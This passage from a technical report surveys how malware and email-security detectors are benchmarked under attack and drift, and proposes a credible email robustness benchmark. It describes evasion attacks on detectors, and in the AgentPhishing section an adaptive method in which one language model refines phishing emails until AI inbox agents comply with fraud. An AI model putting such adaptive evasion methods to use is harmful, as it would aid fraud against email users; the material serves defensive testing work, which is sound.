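No figure in the table is an estimate for a commercial product. A product can block a perfectly rewritten email because its sending server has a bad reputation or its link leads to a known phishing page. The gap between a filter's text rules and a working installation can be very large. SpamAssassin detected only 9% of the malicious emails in Shang and colleagues' collection, but the test excluded the outside reputation services it normally uses, so the 9% doesn't measure how well an installed filter works.

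Rewording a mass phishing campaign doesn't hide its link or server, which a filter can still check. But a business email compromise message may have no link or attachment and may come from a real supplier's stolen account, so the filter has to rely more on what the message asks for and whether the sender usually makes such requests. Rewording therefore probably matters most for this kind of fraud. The public collections contain very little of it, and none of the experiments in the table reports it separately.

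Several of these models detected 98% or 99% of phishing in an ordinary test, then lost a tenth or more of those detections to changes that required no knowledge of the model. A vendor's product with additional defences may lose much less, but its ordinary detection rate is not evidence of that.

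## What do malware benchmarks show about ranking detectors under attack and over time?

The email experiments used different data, attacks and thresholds, so nobody can combine their results into one ranking. Malware researchers have solved more of this problem, because they can train many detectors on the same files and attack them all the same way. They follow the example of RobustBench, a public leaderboard from 2021 for image classifiers tested against a standard set of attacks. The closest equivalent for malware is EXE-Bench, which Ponte and colleagues published in July 2026.

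### Thirty detectors and four scores

EXE-Bench compares 30 detectors of Windows malware that examine programs without running them. One is a gradient-boosted decision tree (GBDT), which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and uses expert-designed features, such as which functions a program imports. Five are neural networks that read a file's raw bytes. The other 24 are variants of four of those networks, modified to have a mathematical guarantee of robustness to small changes.

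Ponte and colleagues trained every detector on the same 600,000 or so programs, dated 2017 or earlier, and gave it four scores between 0 and 1:

- Performance (*P*) is the F1 score on other programs from the same period.
- Stability over time (*T*) is the average F1 score on programs from 2019 to 2022, weighted by the number of programs in each four-month period.
- Robustness (*R*) is the area under the curve of detection against the number of bytes changed.
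- Speed (*I*) is $e^{-t}$, where $t$ is the average number of seconds the detector takes per file without a graphics processor.

The overall score is the plain average, $(P+T+R+I)/4$.

The three attacks alter programs without breaking them. One overwrites most of an old header that Windows keeps only for compatibility. Another inserts content between a program's headers and its first section. The third, called GAMMA, copies up to 50 sections from harmless programs into the malware. For each attack, a genetic algorithm tries variants, keeps the ones the detector scores as least suspicious, and builds new variants from them.

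| Detector | *P* | *T* | *R* | *I* | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDT | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn (reads 100 KB of the file) | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv (reads 2 MB) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv (reads 500 KB) | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 (treats the bytes as a picture) | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| BBDnn, certifiable by random deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

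The GBDT leads on the first three scores, so including robustness doesn't change the winner, but it does change most of the ranking below it. MalConv is second on performance but roughly eleventh on robustness, and ResNet18 is fifth on performance but joint last on robustness. A buyer who saw only the first column would have little reason to prefer one of these six detectors over another.

The overall ranking also depends on the weight given to speed. The last detector in the table takes about three seconds per file, which puts it 22nd of 30. Without the speed score it would be fourth. Three seconds is a long time on a laptop that checks every program it opens, but it might be acceptable in a mail filter that already holds messages while it opens their attachments. If speed counted for about 30% of the total instead of 25%, BBDnn would tie with the GBDT for first place. Ponte and colleagues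 provide a dashboard where users can set their own weights, which is more useful than the default average.

False positives are harder to assess. Ponte and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate at 1% only for the six detectors that aren't certifiable. They report that the GBDT still detects nearly all unaltered malware at 0.1%, but they don't report robustness at that rate, so the detectors' ranking under attack at a threshold suitable for email is unknown.

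BBDnn's robustness may also be partly accidental. It reads only the first 100 KB of each file, and GAMMA often puts its harmless material after that point. An attacker who knew this would put the material earlier.

### Detectors in a pipeline

Antivirus products, like email filters, usually combine several detectors. Two months later, some of the same researchers built such a combination, a three-layer pipeline called OBELISK, in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026). The first layer compares a file with 236 signatures (patterns from known malware) and a list of known safe files. The second is a GBDT. The third runs the program in an emulator, a simulated computer, and a neural network classifies its behavior. Emulation takes about eight seconds per file.

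In the standard version, the GBDT can flag a file as malware but can't clear it, so every program that seems harmless goes on to the emulator unless it is on the safe list. The researchers compared this version with 36 others in which the GBDT could also clear a file if its estimated probability of malware was below a cutoff. In some of these, they saved more time by training the later layers only on files that earlier layers had left undecided.

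The standard version took at least four seconds per file on average, roughly ten times as long as most of the others. The version that was quickest to train still detected about 96% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%, so it would look like an obvious choice on an ordinary test.

The researchers then attacked all 37 versions with altered copies of 700 malicious programs. They counted a program as evading a version if at least one of several attacks got it through. The standard version was the most robust in almost every scenario, and the versions that saved the most training time were the least robust. If an attacker gets a file's score below the GBDT's cutoff, the file is never run in the emulator. When altered files did reach the third layer of the quickest-to-train version, that layer stopped almost none of them. It had been trained on only 3,373 emulation reports, compared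 with 67,611 in the standard version.

Signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks on the standard version when the attacker ignored them, but only about 25% when the attacker knew them and avoided triggering them. Some of the protection therefore depended on keeping the signatures secret and would be lost if they leaked. Even failed attacks slowed the pipelines, because more files reached the emulator.

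These results probably overstate how well all 37 versions resist attack. The researchers designed their attacks against a substitute model or the first two layers, then tried them on the whole pipeline. They didn't attack the third layer directly, and they never let an attacker learn from the pipeline's final verdicts because waiting for the emulator after each attempt would have taken too long.

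### Drift and the TESSERACT rules

Testers often hide drift by accident when they shuffle several years of files, train the detector on most of them and test it on the rest. Malware comes in families of related programs, so the detector has usually trained on relatives of even the newest test files. A deployed detector can train only on files that predate the ones it has to classify.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three rules for a realistic test:

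1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. Within each test period, the malicious and benign files must come from the same dates. Otherwise the detector can separate them by age.
3. The test must contain a realistic proportion of malware, which they estimated at 10% for Android apps.

They applied the rules to 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. DREBIN, a well-known detector, had an F1 score of 0.91 with shuffled data, but only 0.58 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next two years. The F1 score of MaMaDroid, another detector, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

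The third rule can matter even more. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on mostly malicious apps and tested it in time order, it scored 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.96 when 90% were. The model and its detection rate were the same in both cases, but precision rose because fewer benign apps meant fewer chances for a false alarm.

An invented example shows how shuffling hides decay. Suppose a detector catches 95% of files from malware families in its training data and 45% of files from new families. We train it on the first quarter of a year, and the families in that data make up 80% of the malware files in the second quarter, 60% in the third and 40% in the fourth. Detection in the second quarter is then $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 45\% = 85\%$. If we shuffle the whole year's files instead, nearly every family appears in the training data.

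| Test files from | Detection, shuffled split | Detection, time-ordered split |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | about 95% | 85% |
| Third quarter | about 95% | 75% |
| Fourth quarter | about 95% | 65% |

To summarise such a decline in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues use the area under time:

$$\text{area under time} = \frac{\frac{1}{2}f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_{N-1} + \frac{1}{2}f_N}{N-1}$$

Here $f_k$ is the detector's performance in test period $k$, and $N$ is the number of periods. The first and last periods count half because the curve starts and ends there. The area under time is $(42.5\% + 75\% + 32.5\%)/2 = 75\%$ for the time-ordered split and 95% for the shuffled split.

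Ranking by area under time changed the order of the three detectors in their study. MaMaDroid had the best published score, 0.99, but came last with an area under time of 0.32. The neural network scored 0.64 and DREBIN 0.58. DREBIN was better than the neural network for the first few months, so a company that retrains often might prefer DREBIN.

The area under time is an average, so it hides the trend. A detector that stayed at 75% all year would get the same score as the one in the example, which is heading for 55%. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) therefore also measures the slope of the decline. The score also depends on the dates used to split the data. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) repeated the calculation with several splits and found that DREBIN averaged 0.72 on one dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.06, while a neural-network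 version averaged 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The 0.02 gap is much smaller than the variation between splits, so a single split could easily have ranked either one first.

EXE-Bench weights each period by its number of files because the area under time counts a period with two files as much as one with a hundred. But the first months of 2022 supply 18,864 of the 43,504 files in its time test, so that period determines 43% of the score. A detector could fail badly in a period with few files and its score would hardly drop.

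### How fast detectors decay

In the longest test of drift, *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained a gradient-boosted model on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated it. It missed 1.7% of malware from those two years, 51% from 2016 and 2017, and 64% from 2018 onwards, though results varied widely from year to year. Its false-positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so a company that tracked only false positives would have thought the detector was improving.

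A detector's performance can decline only slightly over a few months. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides data on 3.2 million files, with 52 weeks for training and the next 12 for testing. Its basic model detected 94.5% of the malware in the test weeks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

EMBER2024 also has a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products detected at first. At least five unrelated products flagged each file when they scanned it again a month or more later. The model's area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all detection rates, was 0.57 on these files and 0.997 on the ordinary test.

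That comparison exaggerates the difficulty of the challenge set. Half of the ordinary test files are malicious, but when Joyce and colleagues combine the challenge set with the benign test files, only about 2% of the mix is malicious, and precision falls when malware is rarer. A fairer measure is the chance that a random malicious file scores lower than a random benign one, which doesn't depend on the proportions. That chance rose from 0.3% on the ordinary test files to 4.6% with the challenge set, so the challenge files are still much harder, by a factor of about 15 on this measure.

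Files from 75 families absent from the training data were easier for the model than the challenge set. It scored 0.90 on them, though they made up less than 1% of the files in that test. New malware is therefore not necessarily evasive, and a benchmark that tests only one of the two can't measure how well a detector handles the other.

The challenge set is still a static attack set, with no unaltered versions of the same files for comparison. It also favours any new detector over the antivirus products used to define it, because it contains only files that all of those products missed at first.

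### Does updating a detector protect it?

Vendors respond to drift by retraining, which helps more in some cases than in others. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, found that retrained classifiers may still not perform consistently over time. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), periodically retrained detectors stayed about 98% accurate on four malware families, but accuracy on a fifth fell to 60% in the middle of the year.

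Li and colleagues asked whether a detector that keeps up with drift also withstands attack. They studied AdvDA, which converts each program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. Each month it trains on 500 newly labelled files along with its original training data. During training, a second network learns to tell old files from new ones, while the detector learns to represent files in a way that makes them hard to tell apart. This is meant to help the detector apply what it learned about old malware to new malware.

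Li and colleagues updated AdvDA monthly from July to November 2024 and tested each version on the following month's files. They used two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses full access to the model to slightly change every pixel of the picture. MalGuise changes the program itself, using only the detector's score. Each defence was further training on files altered by one of these attacks.

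| Training | PGD success (stronger setting) | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates only | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Plus weak PGD, old and new files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Plus strong PGD, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| Plus MalGuise, new files | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Plus MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

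The attack success rates cover only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught before it was altered. The table shows five of those versions.

Neither defence worked reliably against the other attack. Training on weak PGD changes gave little protection against stronger ones. A vendor that trains its filter on last year's evasions and tests it on similar ones could report excellent robustness while remaining vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

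PGD is a feature-space attack, so its 100% success doesn't mean that criminals could evade AdvDA every time. MalGuise is more realistic, and AdvDA resisted it fairly well even without a defence. In a check by Li and colleagues, MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv. But MalConv differs from AdvDA in almost every respect, and they didn't attack a version of AdvDA without the monthly updates, so we can't tell whether updating helped. We know only that it was far from enough against PGD.

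### What a certified detector guarantees

A certified detector comes with a proof that certain changes can't turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) describes a simple way to build one. The detector uses only features that an attacker can increase but not decrease. For instance, someone who has a malicious program but not its source code can easily add sections to it but would struggle to remove the functions it imports. The detector also uses a model whose maliciousness score never falls when a feature rises.

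If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features for program $x$ and $f$ is the model's score, any permitted change from $x$ to $x'$ gives

$$\phi(x) \le \phi(x') \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(\phi(x)) \le f(\phi(x')).$$

So a program that starts above the threshold stays above it, however many permitted changes the attacker makes.

The proof covers only permitted changes, so it no longer applies if an attacker who has the source code removes imported functions. It also covers only malware that the detector flagged before any changes. An email filter that only counts suspicious words has a similar guarantee against padding, because adding innocent words can't lower the count, but it has no guarantee against misspelling.

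The guarantee can also make a detector much less accurate. Gimenez and colleagues used 40 hand-picked features to compare ordinary gradient-boosted trees with a version whose score could never fall. The chance that a malicious file scored above a benign one was 92.3% for the ordinary trees and 76.2% for the guaranteed version. Yet when they ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files, the ordinary trees withstood all eight on 99% of the files, compared with 100% for the guaranteed version. Most of the robustness came from choosing features that are hard to manipulate.

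Other certificates rely on voting. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) make many randomly altered copies of a file's features and take the majority verdict. In their worked example, 90 of 100 copies are classified as malicious. After allowing for sampling error, they calculate that the verdict can't change if the attacker moves the features by a total distance of less than 0.23.

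That distance has no obvious meaning for a real program. If one feature is the unscaled number of sections, adding one section changes it by 1, which is outside the guarantee. There is also some doubt about the calculation, because it uses a formula for random noise added to every feature, whereas Giri and colleagues blank out some groups of features and add noise to only a tenth of the rest.

Certifiable detectors can be less robust than ordinary ones when attackers make larger changes than the certificate covers. In EXE-Bench, the ordinary BBDnn scored 0.79 for robustness, while its six certifiable variants scored between 0.45 and 0.62. Several of these variants classify pieces of a file separately and then take a vote, so an attacker can get malware past them by adding enough harmless material.

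### What carries over to email

The rules about time and class ratios apply to email with little change. Malicious messages are usually much rarer than 10% of mail, and phishing campaigns often end within a day, so monthly test periods could miss most of the decay. The pipeline results should also apply to email. Microsoft's filter opens links in a sandbox only if earlier checks found them suspicious, which creates the same kind of weakness as OBELISK's cutoff, because a link that looks harmless enough avoids the closest inspection.

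Large-scale automated attacks are harder to transfer to email. EXE-Bench could alter thousands of programs without human checks because its changes preserve a program's behaviour, and a tester can run any doubtful file to confirm that it still works. No such test exists for whether an accounts clerk would believe an invoice. Gimenez and colleagues point out that a malware victim never looks at the program's bytes, so the attacker can add as much as necessary. A phishing victim reads the message, which limits what the attacker can add. An email benchmark will therefore need human judges and will probably have far fewer test items.

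Malware also differs from email in that most of the evidence is in the file itself. A mail filter may judge the same message differently for different recipients, because it uses whether the sender has written to that person before and what they usually discuss. A benchmark that only alters isolated messages doesn't test this defence, or an attacker who gets around it by stealing a supplier's account.

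Using this history makes the time rule stricter, because the filter should see only the mail that arrived before the message it is judging. Suppose a fraudster's first message arrives in March and the clerk replies several times in April before anyone notices the fraud. If the tester gives the filter the whole year's correspondence, the fraudster will already look like an established contact when the filter judges the March message.

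## What would a credible robustness benchmark for email security contain?

Existing tests supply roughly half of what a robustness benchmark for email would need. Labs build realistic attacks, run complete products and give them time to learn a company's habits. AMTSO's *Scam and Phishing Testing Guidelines* (2026) also provide technical definitions for testing protection against scams and phishing. But none of the labs discussed earlier publishes how much detection a product loses to an attacker who adapts to it, and none counts false alarms on a large sample of real business mail.

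The specification below combines existing practices with new proposals. A proposal is "new" if it doesn't appear in the published methods of Virus Bulletin, SE Labs or Artifact Security.

| Part | Failure it prevents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Results by attack class, with no pooled rate | Easy bulk phishing hides missed fraud | Class results exist at SE Labs; dropping the total is new |
| Live, crafted and adaptive tracks | A product looks robust because nobody attacked it in particular | Live and crafted tests exist; the adaptive track is new |
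| Whole product, with fixed licence and settings | A vendor enters a specially tuned version | Exists at Virus Bulletin; locking the settings is new |
| False-positive ceiling on real business mail | A product scores well by blocking too much | Virus Bulletin has a ceiling; the business mail is new |
| Warm-up period | A product that learns relationships has none to learn | Exists at SE Labs and Artifact Security; a longer period is new |
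| Query, time and money budgets | One product faces a more determined attacker than another | New |
| Blind checks of altered messages | Gibberish counts as a successful evasion | New |
| Hidden test messages, used once | Vendors prepare for the test instead of for attackers | New as a rule |
| Retest with fresh attacks | Blocking the old test messages passes for improvement | New |

### Attack classes and tracks

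Four classes of attack would cover most of what buyers worry about: phishing for passwords, malware, business email compromise (BEC) from an outside address, and payment fraud sent from a supplier's hijacked account. The last two should be scored separately because a check for lookalike domains can stop an outside impostor but not someone using a hijacked account. A buyer who wants a single number can weight the classes to match the company's risks.

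Within each class, the lab should also record the technique. *How to effectively test email security in a rapidly evolving threat landscape*, a post by the email security vendor xorlab, lists several, including altered QR codes and fake CAPTCHAs that keep automated scanners away from a phishing page. The post also reports that 53% of xorlab's simulated attacks reached inboxes on average. A buyer can't tell from that average whether products are mediocre against every technique or fail almost completely against a few.

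The live track would relay real attacks as they arrive, and the crafted track would send fraudulent emails that the lab wrote. In the adaptive track, an attacker would rework some of the crafted emails separately against each product.

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) gives a good reason to report adaptive results separately. The study tested AI agents that manage a person's inbox, which can be tricked into acting on a message as well as trusting it. All six agents caught every phishing email drawn from old public collections, so those emails could not show which agents were safer. The researchers then had one language model write new phishing emails while a second revised the writing instructions based on each agent's responses, keeping only revisions that did more damage. They scored susceptibility from 0 to 1, mostly on missed phishing and compliance with the fraudster's request.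 Qwen3.7-Plus went from 0.12 on unadapted synthetic emails to 0.95 on adapted ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed comparatively little.

These agents saw only the sender, subject, text and links, so the results don't predict how a complete filter would do. The procedure is still a useful model because the attacker learned a way of writing and then applied it to new emails. A real fraudster can't send the accounts clerk 20 drafts, but can practise on an email account behind the same filter. In the adaptive track, the attacker should likewise practise on one set of email accounts, then send a single final version to another set, and only that version should count.

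### Settings, false alarms and warm-up

Email products combine several defences, so the lab has to test them together. AMTSO's *Whole Product Testing Guidelines* (2018) make the same argument for antivirus software. Virus Bulletin already names the Microsoft licences it uses and allows only versions that any customer can get. A benchmark should go further and lock the settings, so that a vendor can't use strict ones for attacks and lenient ones for legitimate mail.

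*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) shows why a benchmark needs a false-positive ceiling. Of the three models tested on 189 altered phishing emails, only Grok-3 caught them all. It had also caught all 189 in their original form, but it had the lowest accuracy, 88%, on a balanced set of phishing and legitimate mail. A model that flags too much mail would produce these results, and a ranking based only on the attack would have put Grok-3 first.

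A reasonable ceiling for false positives is 1 in 10,000 legitimate messages. A company that receives 20,000 legitimate messages a day would then lose at most about two of them. The benchmark should still publish results for products that exceed the ceiling, but leave them out of the ranking.

Products that learn who normally writes to whom need a longer warm-up period than the 10 days or two weeks that existing tests allow. Many suppliers invoice monthly, so half of them might not send a genuine invoice in two weeks. In 60 days, most monthly correspondents would write twice. The lab could also insert fraud from a hijacked account into real conversations from the warm-up period.

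### What the attacker may spend

The adaptive track needs limits on practice messages, spending and working time because each restrains a different kind of attacker. The message limit matters most for someone probing the live product. The spending limit restrains automated rewriting, which could otherwise run for weeks against a private copy of the filter. The time limit keeps the lab from having its best attacker spend a month on one product while a trainee spends an afternoon on another. A workable allowance for each fraud might be 20 practice messages, 10 minutes of a person's time and $2 of language-model use.

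The attacker's $2 will soon buy more. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, $2 next year would buy what costs $26 now. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, gives a fall of 47% per quarter, which would almost double what the attacker could buy from one quarterly edition to the next. A product's detection rate under attack could therefore drop between editions even if the product was as good as before.

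It is uncertain how fast prices fall. Roodman and Bye found that they fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year for game puzzles and 16 to 19 for mathematics, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3 to 1,000. None of these estimates covers the price of a persuasive email, so adjusting the budget for price changes would be guesswork.

A benchmark would be better with two attackers. One would use the same downloadable model, instructions and number of attempts every year, so that changes in its success mostly reflect changes in the products. The other would spend $2 on whatever model is best value at the time, which shows what a product faces now. If detection holds steady against the first attacker but falls against the second, attackers have improved faster than the product.

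In the benchmark, blind human judges should check every altered message from either attacker that evades a product, and any they reject shouldn't count as an evasion. Tan and colleagues instead used a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge whether their emails were realistic, but the same model also proposed the changes to the writing instructions. It passed or failed each batch on its average score, so a few absurd emails could have got through with the good ones.

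### How many messages are enough?

To estimate a detection rate *D* to within a margin $E$ at 95% confidence, a lab needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, D(1-D)}{E^2}$$

independent messages. For a rate near 95% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is

$$n = \frac{3.84 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}{0.02^2} \approx 460.$$

Each class needs its own 460 messages to measure a 95% detection rate to within 2 points. The margin grows as detection falls towards 50%, where 460 messages give 4.6 points either way and a 2-point margin would take about 2,400. A lab that accepted a 4-point margin at 95% detection would need only about 115 messages per class, a quarter as many.

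Samples in published work are often smaller. In the test of three language models, 8 of the 189 altered emails got past GPT-4o, a measured attack success rate of 4.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. AMTSO's *Sample Selection for Testing* (2016) says that tens of samples are hardly ever enough and that testers should quote a margin of error where practical.

Measuring false positives takes far more messages because they are rare. By the $3/n$ rule, a product must classify about 30,000 legitimate messages without error to support a claim of fewer than 1 false positive in 10,000. Requiring a perfect record is harsh, though, because a product with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the claimed limit, would still make at least one error in 30,000 messages about a quarter of the time.

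A larger sample can allow a few errors and still support the same claim:

| Errors allowed | Legitimate messages needed | Chance that a 1-in-100,000 product passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 92% |
| 3 | 78,000 | 99% |

The last option is the fairest to good products, and the extra messages cost little if the mail comes from a real company.

### Why variants don't count separately

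A lab could write 46 frauds, make 10 versions of each and report 460 test messages. If a filter recognises a fake invoice by its bank details, it will probably catch all 10 versions, so the other nine add little information. AMTSO's *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2016), which sets out opposing arguments about malware that testers make themselves, includes this reply to padding a test this way: "you only have the number of samples you started with".

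Toth and colleagues provide data on how strong the effect is. They had seven versions of each of 3,300 emails. Given only the subject and text, Gemini-3.1-Pro sorted 73.3% of all the messages correctly into phishing, spam or valid. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all seven versions right for about 11% of the emails and all seven wrong for fewer than one email, but it got all seven right for 61% and all seven wrong for 14%, or 467 emails.

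Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if versions of the same message are independent and 1 if they always share the same result. With $m$ versions of each message, a sample of $n$ is worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent messages. The published totals imply that $\rho$ was between about 0.6 and 0.8. Part of that arises because spam was much harder than the other two classes, so the correlation within one class is probably lower. Even at 0.5, the lab's 460 messages would be worth about 84, and the margin would be 4.7 points instead of 2.

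Versions of the same fraud still help show which change got past a filter. But the lab should count only the original frauds when it calculates margins of error, and treat frauds as related if they share a template, a server or a story. Asking one language model for 460 fake invoices wouldn't solve the problem either, since the invoices would probably have similar patterns.

### Borrowing mail that nobody can share

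Realistic false-positive testing needs contracts, complaints, payroll queries and other mail that no company will publish. Researchers had the same problem in 2005 at TREC, a series of evaluations run by NIST. According to Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006), the organisers used both public and private collections, and the owners of the private mail ran the filters on it themselves.

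The following year's test, which Cormack describes in *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, worked the same way. Its two private collections held 18,313 legitimate messages, which would be enough to support a false-positive rate of about 1 in 6,000. Results were generally consistent across the private and public mail, although one private collection was harder. *A Mail Client Plugin for Privacy-Preserving Spam Filter Evaluation* (2008) applied the idea to individual users, with a plugin that tested filters inside their own mailboxes. The plugin sent the researchers only summary results, after the user had checked them.

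TREC could do this because its filters ran on a single computer without network access. Modern products can't run on a sealed machine because they run in the vendor's cloud and look up the reputation of senders and links. But the mail's owner can connect several products to the same incoming mail, as companies already do when they test a new filter. Each product would record its verdict without acting on it, and only counts would leave the company.

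The company's staff would have to check only the messages that at least one product flagged, which is 780 of the 78,000 if the products together flag 1%. Any fraud that all the products missed would wrongly count as legitimate, but a few such messages would hardly change the false-positive rate.

A company that volunteers has to let every participating vendor process its mail. A hospital or law firm may refuse, so the volunteers won't represent all businesses. Gateways are harder to include because they normally sit in the delivery path, and a forwarded copy may fail authentication checks that the original passed. One wrongly blocked supplier can cause dozens of false positives, so the lab should report how many senders were affected as well as how many messages.

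### Fake companies and recognisable accounts

The crafted and adaptive tracks need an invented company, whose mail may look odd in ways unrelated to fraud. Cormack faced a similar problem when he mixed about 38,000 spam messages into legitimate mail from elsewhere. He rewrote names, addresses and dates to match, then trained two spam filters on the result and examined the clues they had learned, which included incorrect daylight saving times and the wrong versions of server software. He removed these clues because a filter could have scored well by spotting them.

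A lab can automate that check by training a simple classifier on everything except the content, such as headers, timestamps and formatting. If the classifier can separate the crafted attacks from the crafted legitimate mail, the lab has left a clue. The sending address is an obvious place to look. SE Labs sends its threats from different ranges of IP addresses than its legitimate messages. Real criminals also use their own servers, but if the lab has only a few ranges, a product could flag those ranges after the first day and block later messages from them without examining them. Timing can be another clue. In a January 2024 test listed in Tolly's *Reports & Publications*, the lab mixed in harmless messages to avoid sending an unbroken stream of attacks.

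A vendor might also recognise the test itself. Virus Bulletin, for example, addresses its test mail to the domain vbspamtest.com. A vendor could apply stricter rules to that domain without anyone noticing, though there is no evidence that any vendor has done so.

To find out whether a product performs better on accounts the vendor knows are being tested, the lab could use some known accounts and some disguised ones. It would buy ordinary licences for the disguised accounts through resellers, under unremarkable company names. The vendor would check the settings on the known accounts, and the lab would copy them to the disguised ones. The lab would then assign frauds to the two groups at random. If the product caught 97% of 230 frauds on the known accounts and 85% of 230 on the disguised ones, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

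### Secrecy when the product is in the cloud

Testing a cloud product reveals the hidden test set to the vendor, which receives a copy of each message as soon as the lab sends it. For this reason, AMTSO warns testers not to scan samples with cloud products before a test. Every scored message should be new to the product, with its own domain and link, and the lab should never reuse it to score a later version.

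The lab can publish the test messages after the test so that others can check its work. *TREC 2007 Spam (and Email) Track Guidelines* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) set a similar order, in which participants submitted their filters before the public data was released. Keeping the messages secret until then does let a lab drop awkward ones after seeing the results. To prevent this, the lab could publish a cryptographic hash of the test set in advance, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the set.

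In the adaptive track, a product that blocks one version of a fraud, original or altered, may then be more likely to block the other. Sending the original first in half the cases, chosen at random, would show whether the order matters.

Cloud products also change during a test. Antivirus testers used to freeze a product and try it on malware that appeared later, but AMTSO records the objection that cloud technology makes this impossible or unprovable. Artifact Security allows updates throughout, which is realistic. But if a lab sent all its phishing in week one and all its payment fraud in week four, it could mistake the effect of an update for a difference between classes. Labs should mix the classes every day and send each crafted fraud to all products within the same hour.

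To test vendors' updates, the lab would give each vendor the messages its product missed, wait 30 days, and run three checks. First, it would resend the old messages, unscored, to see whether the vendor did anything at all. Second, it would send new frauds that use the same techniques, to see whether the fix extends beyond those particular messages. Third, the attacker would start again with the original budget. The published result should come from this third check, since a criminal would respond to the fix too.

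### One design with numbers

A lab testing five products on four classes would need 4 × 460 = 1,840 independent frauds for the crafted track. If each took two hours to write, build and check, the full set would take 3,680 hours.

Adapting every fraud to every product would be too expensive, so the adaptive track uses 150 from each class, or 600 in total. Testing five products therefore takes 3,000 attacks. At the budget suggested above, these attacks require 60,000 practice messages, 500 hours of work and $6,000 of language-model use. The smaller sample widens the margin of error to as much as 8 points either way, which is still narrow enough to distinguish a product that keeps 80% of its detection from one that keeps 50%.

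If 1,000 of the altered messages get through, the lab mixes them with 1,000 others, some of them originals and some legitimate messages. Three judges who spend a minute on each message need 100 hours in total. This brings the whole benchmark to about 4,300 hours, or roughly $320,000 at an assumed $75 an hour, before licences and retesting. Most of that goes on writing the frauds. SE Labs used 26 BEC messages in each of two tests discussed earlier, and cost is probably one reason it didn't use hundreds.

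### Would telemetry or crafted tests be enough?

The case for using telemetry alone is that it records real attacks, on a scale no lab can match, against real customers whose products have had years to learn the customers' habits. Campus Technology's *2026 Attack Landscape Report* (2026) draws on nearly 800,000 attacks against more than 4,600 organisations. Crafted attacks reflect what a tester imagines criminals do. One argument AMTSO lists against them is that if criminals are going to use a technique, testers can just wait and collect real examples.

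Waiting for attacks to appear in telemetry works for common ones, but collecting rare ones this way takes a very large number of users. At the rate Proofpoint reported, about 22 BEC messages a year per 1,000 users get past Microsoft's filter, so collecting 460 in one quarter would require about 84,000 users. Telemetry also leaves out any fraud that nobody recognised, and it rarely includes both the original and disguised versions of the same fraud.

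Crafted tests solve those problems because the lab knows about every attack and can send the same ones to all products. They are the better choice for measuring robustness if only one of the two is possible. Their weakness is that somebody has to choose the frauds, and the test can't show whether those frauds match the ones a customer receives.

In a combined design, the live track can guide the mix of crafted frauds. If a third of real payment frauds arrive as replies in existing conversations, a third of the crafted ones should too. If a product does well on live mail but badly on similar crafted frauds, either the lab's frauds are unrealistic or the live track is missing some of the product's failures.

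Crafted messages can also help estimate how many real frauds went unnoticed. Companies already send staff imitation phishing for training. Suppose a company places 100 imitations directly in inboxes and its staff report 30 of them. If staff also report 60 real frauds in the same period, then about 200 real frauds probably reached inboxes, with sampling error alone giving a range of roughly 150 to 290. This estimate assumes that the imitations are about as easy to notice as the real frauds, which the blind judges could check.

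### A sample scorecard

The figures below are invented. They describe a product that fixed much of its weakness to adapted phishing between the two rounds. Its small gains in the other three classes are within the margin of error.

The benchmark tests Examplemail Filter with a standard business licence and the recommended settings, after a 60-day warm-up. For each fraud, the attacker has a budget of 20 practice messages, 10 minutes and $2, and can see which folder each practice message arrived in.

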